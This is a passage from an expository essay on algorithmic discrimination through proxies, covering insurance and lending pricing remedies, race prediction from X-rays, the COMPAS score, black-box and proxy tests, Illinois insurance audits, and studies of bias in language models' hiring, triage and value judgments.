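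Gillis first checked what the permitted facts reveal. Those facts predicted whether a borrower was older than the local median with an accuracy of 0.84, and marital status with 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The loan data also predicted whether a borrower was Black better than postal area did, the standard example of a proxy for race.

She then removed race and the ten facts most closely correlated with it. The gap in median predicted risk between white and minority borrowers shrank but did not close. It shrank partly because a model with fewer facts distinguishes less between borrowers in general.

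A remaining gap does not prove that a model has reconstructed race, since in the insurance example a €60 gap remained after a complete correction. Gillis's simulated defaults also come from lenders' past decisions, so any bias in those decisions could look like real risk. The predictions of age and marital status are better evidence for her argument because they show that even fairly traditional loan data can make P(d | X) a good guess.

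In *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, Gillis (2024) tested the remedy of training with the attribute and neutralizing it afterwards. She used mortgage data and German credit data to fit a lasso, a kind of regression that penalizes large weights and so drops facts that add little to its accuracy. The weight on race or sex was inconsistent between models, and when she gave everyone the same race or sex, the models produced meaningfully different outcomes and disparities. Her earlier summary, *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions* (2021), reports that even small amounts of noise changed which facts the lasso selected.

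This undermines the remedy. Suppose a car insurer also has customers' shopping records, which reveal sex almost perfectly. A lasso could account for the €200 difference between men and women by putting all the weight on sex and none on the shopping records, or the reverse, and its predictions would be about equally accurate. Averaging removes the difference if the weight is on sex, but if it is on the shopping records, the model has no effect of sex to average out, and men and women continue to pay different prices.

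Gillis also objects, more generally, that the remedy treats the weights in a predictive model as measurements of what each fact contributes, when they are whatever values make the model predict well. Lindholm and colleagues accept a related limit, since they define their price relative to a given model of claims and do not correct for errors in that model.

### Newer pricing methods

One way to avoid the lasso's behavior is to prevent the model from dropping the attribute. In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025) fit one pricing function to men's claims and another to women's, then average the two prices for each customer. The shopping records could not stand in for sex within either function, because each function is fitted to claims from only one sex.

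This removes only one source of instability. If 995 of the 1,000 owners of a certain sports car are men, half the price depends on what five women happened to claim. With enough permitted facts, some combinations occur only among men or only among women. The function for the other group then has to extrapolate, and different models will do this differently. In the extreme case, as with pension status in *James v Eastleigh*, no data could show what a 61-year-old man who had reached pension age would cost.

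Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to let insurers average without holding each customer's true sex or race. A trusted third party keeps a version of the attribute with random errors. Suppose it flips 20 percent of the entries for sex. In the worked example, where men cost €580 on average and women €320, drivers recorded as men would average 0.8 × €580 + 0.2 × €320 = €528, and drivers recorded as women would average €372. Someone who knows the error rate can recover the €580 and €320 without knowing any particular driver's sex. The paper extends this to whole pricing models, including when the error rate is unknown.

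The neural network that Lindholm and colleagues designed also produces a separate price for each group, and it needs the protected attribute for only some customers. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as a conventional network when the data were complete, and much more accurate when many customers' attributes were missing.

In *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, Miao and Pesenti (2026) start with a model that includes the protected attributes. They then change the probabilities of different losses as little as needed to stop a small change in an attribute from affecting the price. If several attributes are protected, they can do this for each one separately and then combine the results.

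Their method does not seem to answer Gillis's objection. If the model had put all its weight on the shopping records, its sensitivity to sex would already be zero and there would be nothing to correct. Miao and Pesenti also keep expected losses unchanged for customers with the same permitted facts, to avoid cross-subsidies. So premiums equal to expected claims would apparently stay at €560 and €340. The method matters more for the margin that insurers add for risk.

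### Race in X-rays

Deleting a field is even less effective when the data are images, because the information is spread across the pixels. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya, Imon Banerjee and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, where guessing would score 0.5.

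The researchers tested several explanations for the models' ability to predict race, but none accounted for much of it. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an accuracy of 0.55, and the pattern of diseases did so with an accuracy of 0.61. The models could still predict race from X-rays filtered so heavily that radiologists could no longer tell what they were.

Part of the signal may come from how hospitals take and process the images. William Lotter found in 2024 that technical settings influenced models' predictions of race from chest X-rays. Adjusting for those settings, without using anyone's race, reduced a diagnostic model's tendency to miss disease in underserved groups (*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*).

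Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to find race, whereas a diagnostic model may make little use of it. But if race helps predict the outcome, removing the race field will barely change the predictions, because P(d | X) is close to 0 or 1 given the image. In the insurance example, suppose a photograph made it 99 percent certain that the owner of a powerful car was a man. A model without a field for sex would charge him 0.99 × €600 + 0.01 × €400 = €598, almost the same as the €600 it would charge with the field.

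Averaging doesn't help much with images either, because it requires the expected outcome for a patient of another race with the same X-ray. If X-rays identify race almost perfectly, there are hardly any such patients to learn from. A developer may have to try concept erasure, which edits the model's internal representations, as Askari and Golnari did with their X-ray model.

### When leaving out sex hurts women

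In the insurance example, there are as many men as women, so ignoring sex misprices both groups by similar amounts. When one group is much smaller, the errors are usually larger for its members. Suppose that among defendants with a certain criminal record, 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women will reoffend, and that men make up 80 percent of these defendants. A score that ignores sex puts everyone's risk at 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46 percent, which is 4 points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women. Any other single score would also be wrong for at least one group, because their rates differ.

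Corbett-Davies and Goel found a similar pattern in COMPAS, a commercial risk score from 1 to 10, using data from Broward County, Florida. Among people with a score of 7, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court decided whether a judge may use such a score when it takes sex into account. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to charges including trying to flee a traffic officer, and COMPAS rated him high risk. He received six years in prison and argued that using the score violated due process, partly because it considered his sex. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that including sex serves both defendants and the justice system if it makes the score more accurate. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's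 sex when sentencing him.

The pension surcharge in *Manhart* violated Title VII even though it was accurate, but Loomis relied on due process and made no equal-protection claim. He was also a man, so a sex-neutral score would probably have understated his risk a little and overstated women's risk by more.

The parties in *Loomis* disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared each offender with others of the same sex. If a score ranks a woman only against other women, a 7 means she is high-risk for a woman, which may still be a lower risk than a man's 7 represents. A judge who read the two scores as equivalent would overstate her risk, just as if the score had been calculated without sex. Letting a score use sex therefore helps women only if the score uses it to estimate how likely they are to reoffend.

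Leaving out race can cause similar errors in lending. Gillis simulated a lender that predicts default from college attendance, which it treats as a sign of ability. Ability was equally common in every group, but discrimination had kept some able minority applicants out of college. A model without race treated college attendance the same way for everyone, so it overestimated minority borrowers' risk. When she added race, the model could weight attendance differently for each group, and predicted risks became more similar across groups. But including race can widen disparities if race predicts default for other reasons.

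### Models that reconstruct the attribute to equalize results

A model may also reconstruct a forbidden fact because its developers asked for equal results. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018), Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley studied methods that use the protected attribute during training to narrow the gap between groups, but produce a model that does not receive the attribute when it makes decisions. Although these methods resemble averaging, they narrow the gap by making permitted facts stand in for sex, which averaging prevents.

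In one of their examples, an employer hires on the basis of work experience, and the women in the data have less experience and longer hair than the men. An ordinary model ignores hair, which has nothing to do with the job. If the developers require more equal hiring rates but withhold applicants' sex, the model starts to score applicants higher for long hair. A long-haired man then gets an advantage intended for women, while a short-haired woman gets none and may lose her place to him.

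Lipton and colleagues proved that openly using a protected attribute generally gives a better trade-off between accuracy and equal results, and they argue that it is also more honest. American employers cannot easily do this, because Title VII forbids them to adjust test scores by race or sex. The ban may lead them to use models that make the same adjustment less accurately and less visibly.

This complicates the case of a lender choosing between two equally accurate models, neither of which takes race as an input. The model that approves more Black applicants scores everyone by the same formula, but that formula might identify Black applicants from other facts and raise their scores. It may well do this if the developers penalized the racial gap during training. The model probably has little need to infer race if they instead added better evidence of who repays, such as the rent payments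 that Gillis says traditional credit scores leave out.

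## Testing from outside whether a forbidden fact has influence

A lender's approval rates cannot show whether its model scores everyone on evidence of repayment or infers race from other facts. Regulators, journalists and customers usually cannot inspect the model itself, but they may be able to submit profiles and record the results, which engineers call black-box testing, or examine the data the model receives.

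| Test | What the tester needs | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute change | permission to submit edited profiles | Does the decision change when only the protected attribute changes? |
| Proxy screening | one input and each person's group | Does any value of the input come close to revealing the group? |
| Input accountability | one input, a legitimate target and each person's group | Does the input track the group more than the target explains? |
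| Price audit | quoted prices, accepted risk factors and a measure of group | Do groups pay different prices for the same risk? |

Proxy screening and input accountability don't involve querying the model, so neither can show how the model uses an input. Every test except attribute change requires data on people's race or sex, which testers often lack.

### Changing the attribute and nothing else

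The simplest test is to submit a profile, edit the protected attribute and submit the profile again. If the answer changes, the attribute influenced the output. One pair of answers reveals little about thousands of other applicants, so Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, measure the effect over a whole dataset:

influence of an input = Q(real profiles) − Q(profiles with that input replaced at random)

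Q is any result the tester cares about, such as the share of women hired. The tester draws the replacement values at random from the same dataset, which breaks the link between that input and all the others.

In one example, a moving company's software receives each applicant's gender and lifting ability, which are correlated, and approves 20 percent of women. When the tester replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random one, the approval rate stays the same. Randomizing lifting ability instead raises the hiring of women by 20 percent. The software therefore uses lifting ability rather than gender, and the company may be able to defend that as a requirement of the job. A correlation between gender and hiring would not have shown which of the two the software used.

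Datta and colleagues checked the measure by planting discrimination in a model that predicts income. They assigned people to fictitious ZIP codes and made the model reject everyone in the protected group in some of them. As the share of such ZIP codes grew, the measured influence of gender rose almost in proportion. The method also needs little computation, since 37,000 random samples give an estimate at least a 95 percent chance of being within one percentage point of the true value.

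A model passes if editing the field makes little or no difference to the chosen result, so a model without the field passes automatically. Datta and colleagues trained eight pairs of models to predict income or past arrests, with gender included in only one model of each pair. Leaving gender out reduced its measured influence to zero in every case, but the correlation between gender and the predictions never changed by more than 0.013. In one income model, it went from 0.218 to 0.215.

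A tester can learn more by measuring how much each remaining input contributes to the gap between groups. In the income model, marital status contributed more to the gap between men and women than sex itself did. Inputs that correlate with a protected attribute can also narrow a gap. In the arrest model, scrambling people's history of drug use widened the racial gap. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes scores that include influence passing through proxies. These scores depend on a causal model of which attributes affect which others, so a mistake in that model would distort them.

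Changing one input at a time can also miss influence that depends on a combination. Suppose a program approves only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing age alone does nothing, and neither does changing income alone. In practice, no single input made any difference for more than half of the 19,537 people whose results Datta and colleagues examined. They therefore also replace inputs in sets, and average how much an input adds across many sets. This average, called the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where researchers use it to measure voting power.

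Random replacement also creates profiles of people who could not exist, such as a husband recorded as female. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) shows that, because the test includes unrealistic profiles, it can assign an input different amounts of influence in two models that make nearly identical predictions about realistic ones. The two ticket machines at the swimming pool differed in this way. A tester who finds influence should check that it also appears among realistic profiles.

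Mossé and colleagues tried to answer the objection that nobody can change a person's race and nothing else. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make a more fundamental version of this objection about sex in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). They argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what makes it a social category, so it makes little sense to ask how an employer would have treated the same applicant if only their sex were different.

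The obvious reply is that software receives a record, not a person. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), a paper about privacy, points out that changing a value supplied to a program changes neither the attribute it records nor the program's other inputs, so the experiment is well defined. If a model lowers a score when "Black" replaces "white" in a field, that counts heavily against the model, whichever account of race is correct.

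The objection weakens a passing result more than a failing one. If race consists partly of things that reach the model as an address, a school or a name, a test that edits only the race field leaves most of race untested. Swapping names in text written for a language model changes more of what makes up race, but the tester then has to decide what a name stands for.

### Screening inputs for proxies

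A tester who suspects that the model is getting race from another input can examine that input directly. Weerts and colleagues distinguish an input's capacity to stand in for a protected attribute from the model's use of it. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper from November, proposes a test of capacity. The tester divides the input's values into regions, such as tenths of the population, and finds the region where the protected group makes up the largest share. The input counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold:

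T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and B is the strength of evidence the tester requires. Before anyone looks at the input, the odds that a person belongs to the group are π to 1 − π. Learning that the person falls in a certain region multiplies those odds by some number. T is the group's share of a region where that number is exactly B.

It would be simpler to flag any input with a region where the group makes up 95 percent, which means odds of 19 to 1. If the group is half the population, its odds start at 1 to 1, and a region has to multiply them by 19. If the group is 3 percent of the population, its odds start at 3 to 97, and a region has to multiply them by about 614. A fixed cut-off would therefore let through very strong proxies for small minorities. Fixing B moves the cut-off instead:

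| Group's share of the population | B that a fixed 95% cut-off demands | Cut-off when B is fixed at 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 3% | 614 | 37% |

Sharma first tried the test on 10,000 artificial records in which the group made up 20 percent, which put the cut-off at 82.6 percent. In the first input, the group's share rose steadily with the value. The second concentrated the group in a single tenth near the middle, and the third concentrated it in a value that only 1 percent of people had. At one of the stronger settings, the peak share was between 85 and 89 percent for all three, and the test flagged them all. Their correlations with the group were 0.62, 0.02 and 0.18, so a compliance team screening inputs by correlation would probably have caught only the first.

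On the 1994 census data that Weerts and colleagues used, the test flagged "husband" and "wife", as expected. It also flagged work in private households as a proxy for being female, and Haiti and Jamaica as countries of origin that are proxies for being Black. Mutual information, a common overall measure of association, did worse. It ranked the United States above China as a clue to whether someone was Asian or a Pacific Islander, although that group made up 1 percent of the people listed under the United States and 97.5 percent of those listed under China. Mutual information averages over everyone, so a weak clue about the 43,832 people listed under the United States outweighed a near-certain clue about the 122 listed under China.

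The result depends heavily on B, and no regulator has said what B should be. In Californian census data, Sharma found that education was a proxy for belonging to "some other race", a census category that covered 11.7 percent of the records. About 29 percent of people without a high-school diploma were in that category, just above the 28 percent cut-off for a B of 3. With the B of 19 used in the other experiments, the cut-off would have been 72 percent and education would have passed. Sharma suggests that organizations choose B by looking at inputs they already consider acceptable, such as credit scores. A lender could use that advice to pick a B high enough for every input it already uses to pass.

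Most lenders must estimate race from names and addresses, which also distorts the shares. Suppose the estimate is 0.9 for everyone in the group and 0.1 for everyone else. A region where the group makes up 95 percent of people will then appear to have 86 percent. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. The correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the input under test, so it fails for ZIP codes if the estimate of race came from people's addresses.

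Companies usually delete an input that they consider a proxy. Sharma instead trains a second model that adds a correction to each person's value for that input, calculated from their other inputs. The training aims to lower the group's peak share while keeping corrections small. The developer needs data on group membership to train this model, but not to run the finished system. In the Californian data, deleting education lowered the accuracy of an income model from 0.896 to 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. One adjusted version of education lowered the peak share from 29 to 16 percent and avoided about three-quarters of the accuracy loss from deletion.

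These results overstate how much the adjustment hides. The income model receives the adjusted value and the other inputs, which were used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could calculate the correction and subtract it to recover the original value, so together the inputs reveal the group as well as they did before.

Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only single features and that several could each pass but together reveal the group. This would happen with the former boys' school that Weerts and colleagues imagined, where attendance and age would each pass. A pass therefore means that no value of the one input tested is strong evidence of group membership, by a standard the company chose.

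Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Its financial interest matters little for the threshold, which is an application of Bayes' rule that anyone can check. It matters more for the adjustment, which lets a lender keep inputs it would otherwise have to drop, so someone with no stake in the adjustment should test it.

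### Comparing an input with a legitimate target

Many useful inputs differ between groups for reasons that the law accepts. A strength test for movers will pass more men than women, and screening for proxies cannot determine whether that is a problem. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, propose a test that allows an input to differ between groups only to the extent that a legitimate target explains the difference.

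They take the idea from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which a prison system required guards to meet a minimum height and weight. The Supreme Court accepted that a guard might need to be strong. But the prison system had not shown how height and weight related to the strength the job required, and the rule excluded far more women than men.

The input accountability test needs past data on the input, the target and each person's group. For height, the tester first fits

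height = a + b × strength + residual

and then checks whether the residual, the part of height that strength does not explain, differs between women and men. If women are shorter than equally strong men, it does, and height fails. Bartlett and colleagues would then exclude height from the model. They reject the alternative of including sex and averaging it out, partly because averaging adds errors of its own.

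*Algorithmic Accountability*, an earlier version of the paper, illustrates the test with 800 simulated guards. The job requires a strength of 60, and the men average 68 and the women 62. When the prison applied a minimum height of 5 feet 10 inches to 1,200 simulated applicants, it rejected 93 percent of the women and 61 percent of the men. That gap proves little by itself, since the women were weaker on average. But among the guards, the gap between the shares of men and women who met the minimum was 35 percentage points larger than their strength predicted, so height failed the test. A measure of muscle mass passed because its gap differed from the prediction by only about one point, which could easily have been chance. Muscle mass would still favor men overall, but only because the men were stronger.

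The input accountability test is stricter than checking whether an input predicts the target. A neighborhood's racial makeup may predict default slightly, yet a lender who relies on it turns away creditworthy people because of where they live. Neighborhood would fail the test if it still correlated with race among equally creditworthy borrowers.

A biased input can pass the test if the target is biased in the same way. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, had an algorithm that estimated for hospitals how sick patients were, using the cost of their care as the measure. Black patients had historically cost less than equally ill white patients. If a tester used cost as the target, an input that similarly understated Black patients' needs could pass. Bartlett and colleagues recommend checking the target against a second measure. In their simulation, managers' performance ratings underrated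 women, and the ratings failed when checked against muscle mass.

Even random errors in the target can make a fair input fail the test. If the prison measures strength imprecisely, the regression will understate how closely muscle mass follows strength. Because men are stronger on average, some of the difference in muscle mass that strength accounts for will then look like an effect of sex. An unfair input can also pass if the employer sets the target too high. If a job requires a strength of 60 but the employer sets the target at 80, an exam that perfectly identifies people with a strength of 80 would pass the test, even though it turns away women who could do the job.

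Very large datasets cause another kind of false alarm. With two million simulated guards, the muscle-mass measure failed the test although its designers had built it to be unbiased. The difference between women and men was only about a tenth of a percentage point, but with so much data it was statistically significant. A company that keeps better records would therefore be more likely to fail because of a negligible difference.

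### Auditing prices in Illinois

An outsider who cannot get a company's training data may still be able to collect its prices. In the car-insurance example, the charge for a powerful car fell when the insurer put sex back into the model, which showed that the car had been a proxy for sex. An auditor can make the same comparison with quoted prices by fitting one regression that predicts the price from a suspected proxy and a second that adds the protected attribute, then checking how much the weight on the suspected proxy changes.

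In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Fei Huang and Giles Hooker (May 2026) argue that auditors have been calculating the uncertainty of such results incorrectly. An ordinary regression assumes that chance affects the outcome. For example, two identical drivers can have different claims because one happens to crash. The standard error indicates how far chance might have moved the estimate. But most pricing algorithms involve no chance, since the same profile always gets the same quote.

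An auditor's regression is simpler than the pricing formula, so it leaves part of the formula unexplained. That part depends on the inputs, often including the neighborhood, so it can be larger in minority areas than elsewhere. The audit's uncertainty comes from which profiles the auditor happened to submit. Huang and Hooker calculate it from the size of the unexplained part at each profile, whereas the usual formula for uncertainty treats the unexplained part as random noise of the same size everywhere.

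One reanalysis used quotes that the news organization ProPublica had published in 2017, from 34 car insurers across 923 Illinois ZIP codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. For the price difference between minority and white areas, the corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones. Because the usual standard errors were sometimes too large and sometimes too small, auditors could not have fixed them by adding a safety margin.

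The mistake was far larger in the test for proxies. If φ is the weight on the suspected proxy in the first regression and φ′ its weight in the second, the uncertainty of the shift is

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′)

Both regressions use the same prices, so the two weights rise and fall together and the last term cancels most of the others. Auditors usually leave this term out, as if the regressions used separate data. Similarly, if you weigh a suitcase with and without a book on the same faulty scale, the scale's error drops out of the difference. Including the last term made standard errors 92 percent smaller on average.

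The suspected proxy was the state's figure for the average cost of claims in each area. At Farmers Automobile, its weight shifted by 22.2 percent when the audit took the area's racial makeup into account. This shift was 1.07 standard errors by the usual formula, short of the 1.645 needed for statistical significance, but 12.59 by the corrected one. The shift was significant at all 34 insurers under the corrected formula and at none under the usual one. Huang and Hooker had chosen 10 percent as the minimum for a shift large enough to matter, and the shift exceeded that at 16 of the insurers.

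These results do not establish that 16 insurers discriminated. The audit had no information about any individual's race. It classified a ZIP code as minority if census data put at least half of its residents as non-white, and 104 of the 923 ZIP codes met that threshold. The prices were from 2017, but the state's claims figures were from 2012 to 2014, and the claims figures did not reflect each insurer's own losses. If insurers charged more in minority areas for a legitimate reason missing from the data, the audit would have attributed the difference to race. The insurance industry made a similar objection to ProPublica's original analysis.

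A regulator with access to insurers' files could control for much more, but it would often still have to estimate customers' race. Errors in those estimates can distort the measured gap, and better standard errors do not correct the distortion.

### Proving that an effect is small

For years, an Illinois insurer could have truthfully said that the usual proxy test found nothing. A test can find no influence because there is none, because the method is wrong, or because the tester checked too few cases. Suppose race changes a model's decision for one applicant in 10,000. A tester who submits 1,000 random pairs of profiles that differ only in race has about a 90 percent chance of missing the effect.

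Ordinary significance tests start by assuming that there is no gap and look for evidence against that assumption. With little data, they miss large gaps. With a great deal of data, they flag trivial ones, as they did with the two million guards. Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance δ:

|gap| ≥ δ

A company passes only if the data rule this out, which in practice means that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ. Drug regulators developed the method to check that two versions of a medicine work alike. Huang and Hooker apply it to the price gap between minority and white areas, with a tolerance of 5 percent of the average premium, or $18.51 a year. They took the 5 percent from Colorado's 2023 draft rule for life insurers. Three invented insurers show how the verdicts differ:

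| Estimated gap | 90% confidence interval | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | −$30 to $40 | no gap found | not enough information |
| $5 | $3 to $7 | gap found | pass |
| $60 | $50 to $70 | gap found | fail |

Under a significance test, the first insurer benefits from its poor data, because the regulator has to prove that a gap exists. An equivalence test requires the insurer to prove that any gap is small, which gives it a reason to supply more data. Putting the burden of proof on the company seems right when it controls both the model and the records. But small insurers may have too few customers to pass, however fair their prices are. Huang and Hooker would respond to an unclear result by collecting more data or following a procedure agreed in advance, rather than counting it as a failure.

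None of the 34 real insurers passed. After the audit controlled for the state's claims figures and for whether an area was in Chicago, the schoolteacher would have paid $34 to $158 more a year in a minority area. But the result depended heavily on the choice of tolerance. Insurers also had to show that prices in minority areas were between 0.8 and 1.25 times those in white areas, a range based on the four-fifths guideline from employment law. By Huang and Hooker's figures, 17 insurers would have passed if that had been the only requirement.

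Equivalence testing suits an outcome rule better than an input rule. An insurer that uses race to raise some premiums and lower others could still pass if the average premium gap between races is close to zero. A regulator enforcing an input rule could instead apply the method to the attribute-change test, and require a lender to show that editing applicants' race changes the decision in, say, fewer than one case in 1,000. This would put the burden of proof on the lender, but only for a model that has a race field. A lender that had deleted the field would pass automatically, even if its model inferred race from other fields.

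## Language models that read the forbidden fact in ordinary text

A rule that lists forbidden variables has little to apply to when a language model screens job applicants or reads clinical notes. A lender can delete the race field from a table, but the model reads prose, where a name, a college, a volunteer role or a doctor's description of the patient may reveal the protected attribute. The model can infer the attribute without being asked, because it learned from vast amounts of text in which such details go together with race, sex and age.

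Attribute-change tests still work, because a tester can put a different name on a résumé, but the result can depend on which cue the tester changes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. It also cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, which a test that only swaps names would miss.

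### Hiring decisions with only the name changed

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with names on résumés, using 14 language models in place of employers. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, they wrote four pairs of profiles that differed only in a distinctively Black or White name, and asked the model whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen. Other pairs compared men with women. Four of the models show the range of results:

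| Model | Race gap in invitations | Sex gap in invitations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | White names ahead by 2.1 points | men ahead by 1.9 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | none detected | women ahead by 5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black names ahead by 1.0 point | women ahead by 2.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | none detected | none detected |

A field experiment had found that 108 large American employers favored White names by 1.6 points, so GPT-3.5 was slightly more biased than those employers. None of the later models significantly favored White names or men. Gao and colleagues suspect that companies reversed the bias through the training they do after a model has learned from raw text. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023 in their sample, so they cannot show that its bias was typical of its generation.

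Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in the same direction. When they added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Every gap favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

Newer models look better in simpler tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, changing only the applicants' names. After correction for the number of tests, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by about 0.2 percentage points, which could easily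 be chance. Ratings were 0.05 points higher for Black names on a five-point scale. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first helped about as much as any name did.

These results are consistent with those of Karvonen and Marks, whose models also showed little bias on short, plain prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts without company material, so their models might still show a gap in a realistic setting.

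### Emergency care and pain relief

The results of medical studies vary. Omar, Soffer and colleagues, in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gave nine models emergency cases, changing the description of the patient but not the clinical details of each case. The version published in 2025 used 1,000 cases, each in 32 variations, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs, according to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment more often when the patient was described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental-health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for others. The models also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients.

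It is hard to say whether such a bias favors a group or harms it. A patient may benefit from urgent care that a doctor would not have ordered, but an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and a psychiatric assessment prompted by a patient's sexuality does not benefit the patient.

Young and Matthews studied pain, which doctors have tended to undertreat in minority patients. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, short cases that either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them through a name. In 1,386 comparisons, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole set, although they had expected names to reveal a bias that didn't appear with explicit labels. The few differences that remained significant after correction within a single model favored Black patients. Pain ratings were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point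 scale.

The evidence on opioids is weaker, because an initial study of four models could not rule out racial gaps of about 20 percentage points. But the model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. One configuration gave the same White man the higher opioid dose in 6 percent of its responses, and another did so in 93 percent.

Sex bias also varies with the model and the task. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five models on emergency triage by swapping patients' gender. It found bias against women mainly among older women, which does not match the pattern in human emergency care. One of the models, GPT-4.1-Nano, underestimated the urgency of Asian men's cases more often than Asian women's. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, Qwen recommended less pain medication for women.

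Some of these changes may be noise. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which a clinical system changed its recommended action in 8.7 percent of repeated runs of the same prompt. Its caution about controlled substances, such as opioids, changed in 17.9 percent. If swapping a patient's sex changes 10 percent of answers, the tester has to know how many would have changed anyway before attributing the changes to sex.

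The findings of Omar and colleagues held across all nine models and are not due to chance. Their results may differ from Young and Matthews' partly because the two studies tested different characteristics. Another triage audit that Young and Matthews describe found harmful changes in priority when a patient was homeless, used drugs or had a psychiatric history, but not when the patient's race, language or insurance changed. Many input rules do not cover homelessness or drug use.

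### Trading lives by nationality

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked whether language models value people's lives differently by country. They made GPT-4o choose repeatedly between outcomes that involved different numbers of people from different countries. From these choices, they estimated the utility of each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model picks more often. They then fitted a curve for each country:

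U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are fitted separately for each country. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their utilities are equal. For GPT-4o, the exchange rate was about ten American lives to one Japanese life. American lives also ranked below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives.

The logarithm makes these ratios sensitive to small changes. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life equals ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If a were 0.5 for both, the same gap in b would give a ratio of 100. The ranking of countries is therefore better supported than the size of any ratio.

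A more basic objection is that the model had to pick a side. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the same countries with two rating scales. The model again favored some countries over others when the scale had no neutral option, but it answered "No preference" for every pair when the scale included that option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found the same tendency across 24 models. When offered neutral options, they chose them for 48 to 100 percent of questions about their stated preferences.

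The rate also depends on the question's wording. The original questions did not specify that the people in the other option would die. When the question specifies this, GPT-4o's rate falls from about six American lives per Japanese life to fewer than two.

Defenders of the method can reply that a neutral answer may be a learned way of avoiding a sensitive question. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any preference when asked directly. Real choices can also be forced, since a hospital with one ventilator must give it to someone. But software can report a tie and leave the decision to a lottery, as New York's guidelines do for adults. GPT-4o's answers are good evidence that it should not break ties, but weaker evidence that it would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person if it controlled a real rescue.

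*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found a different pattern. It had five models estimate compensation for people's time in different countries and compared the estimates with what national income would predict. All five undervalued time in most Asian and South American countries, while on average they overvalued it in 64.5 percent of countries in Oceania. So even the direction of a national bias depends on what the model is asked to value.

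### Telling the model to ignore the fact

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to consider race or sex. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a brief reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of principles for fair hiring. On plain résumés, these instructions kept racial gaps close to zero in every model they tested.

The researchers then added the employer's name, its location and text from its public careers page, and left the instructions in place. With material from Meta, the gap in favor of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Deleting the page's praise of diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favor minority applicants, made little difference.

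Making the commercial models reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. An employer could therefore test an instruction, find that it works, and then undo its effect by changing an unrelated line of the prompt.

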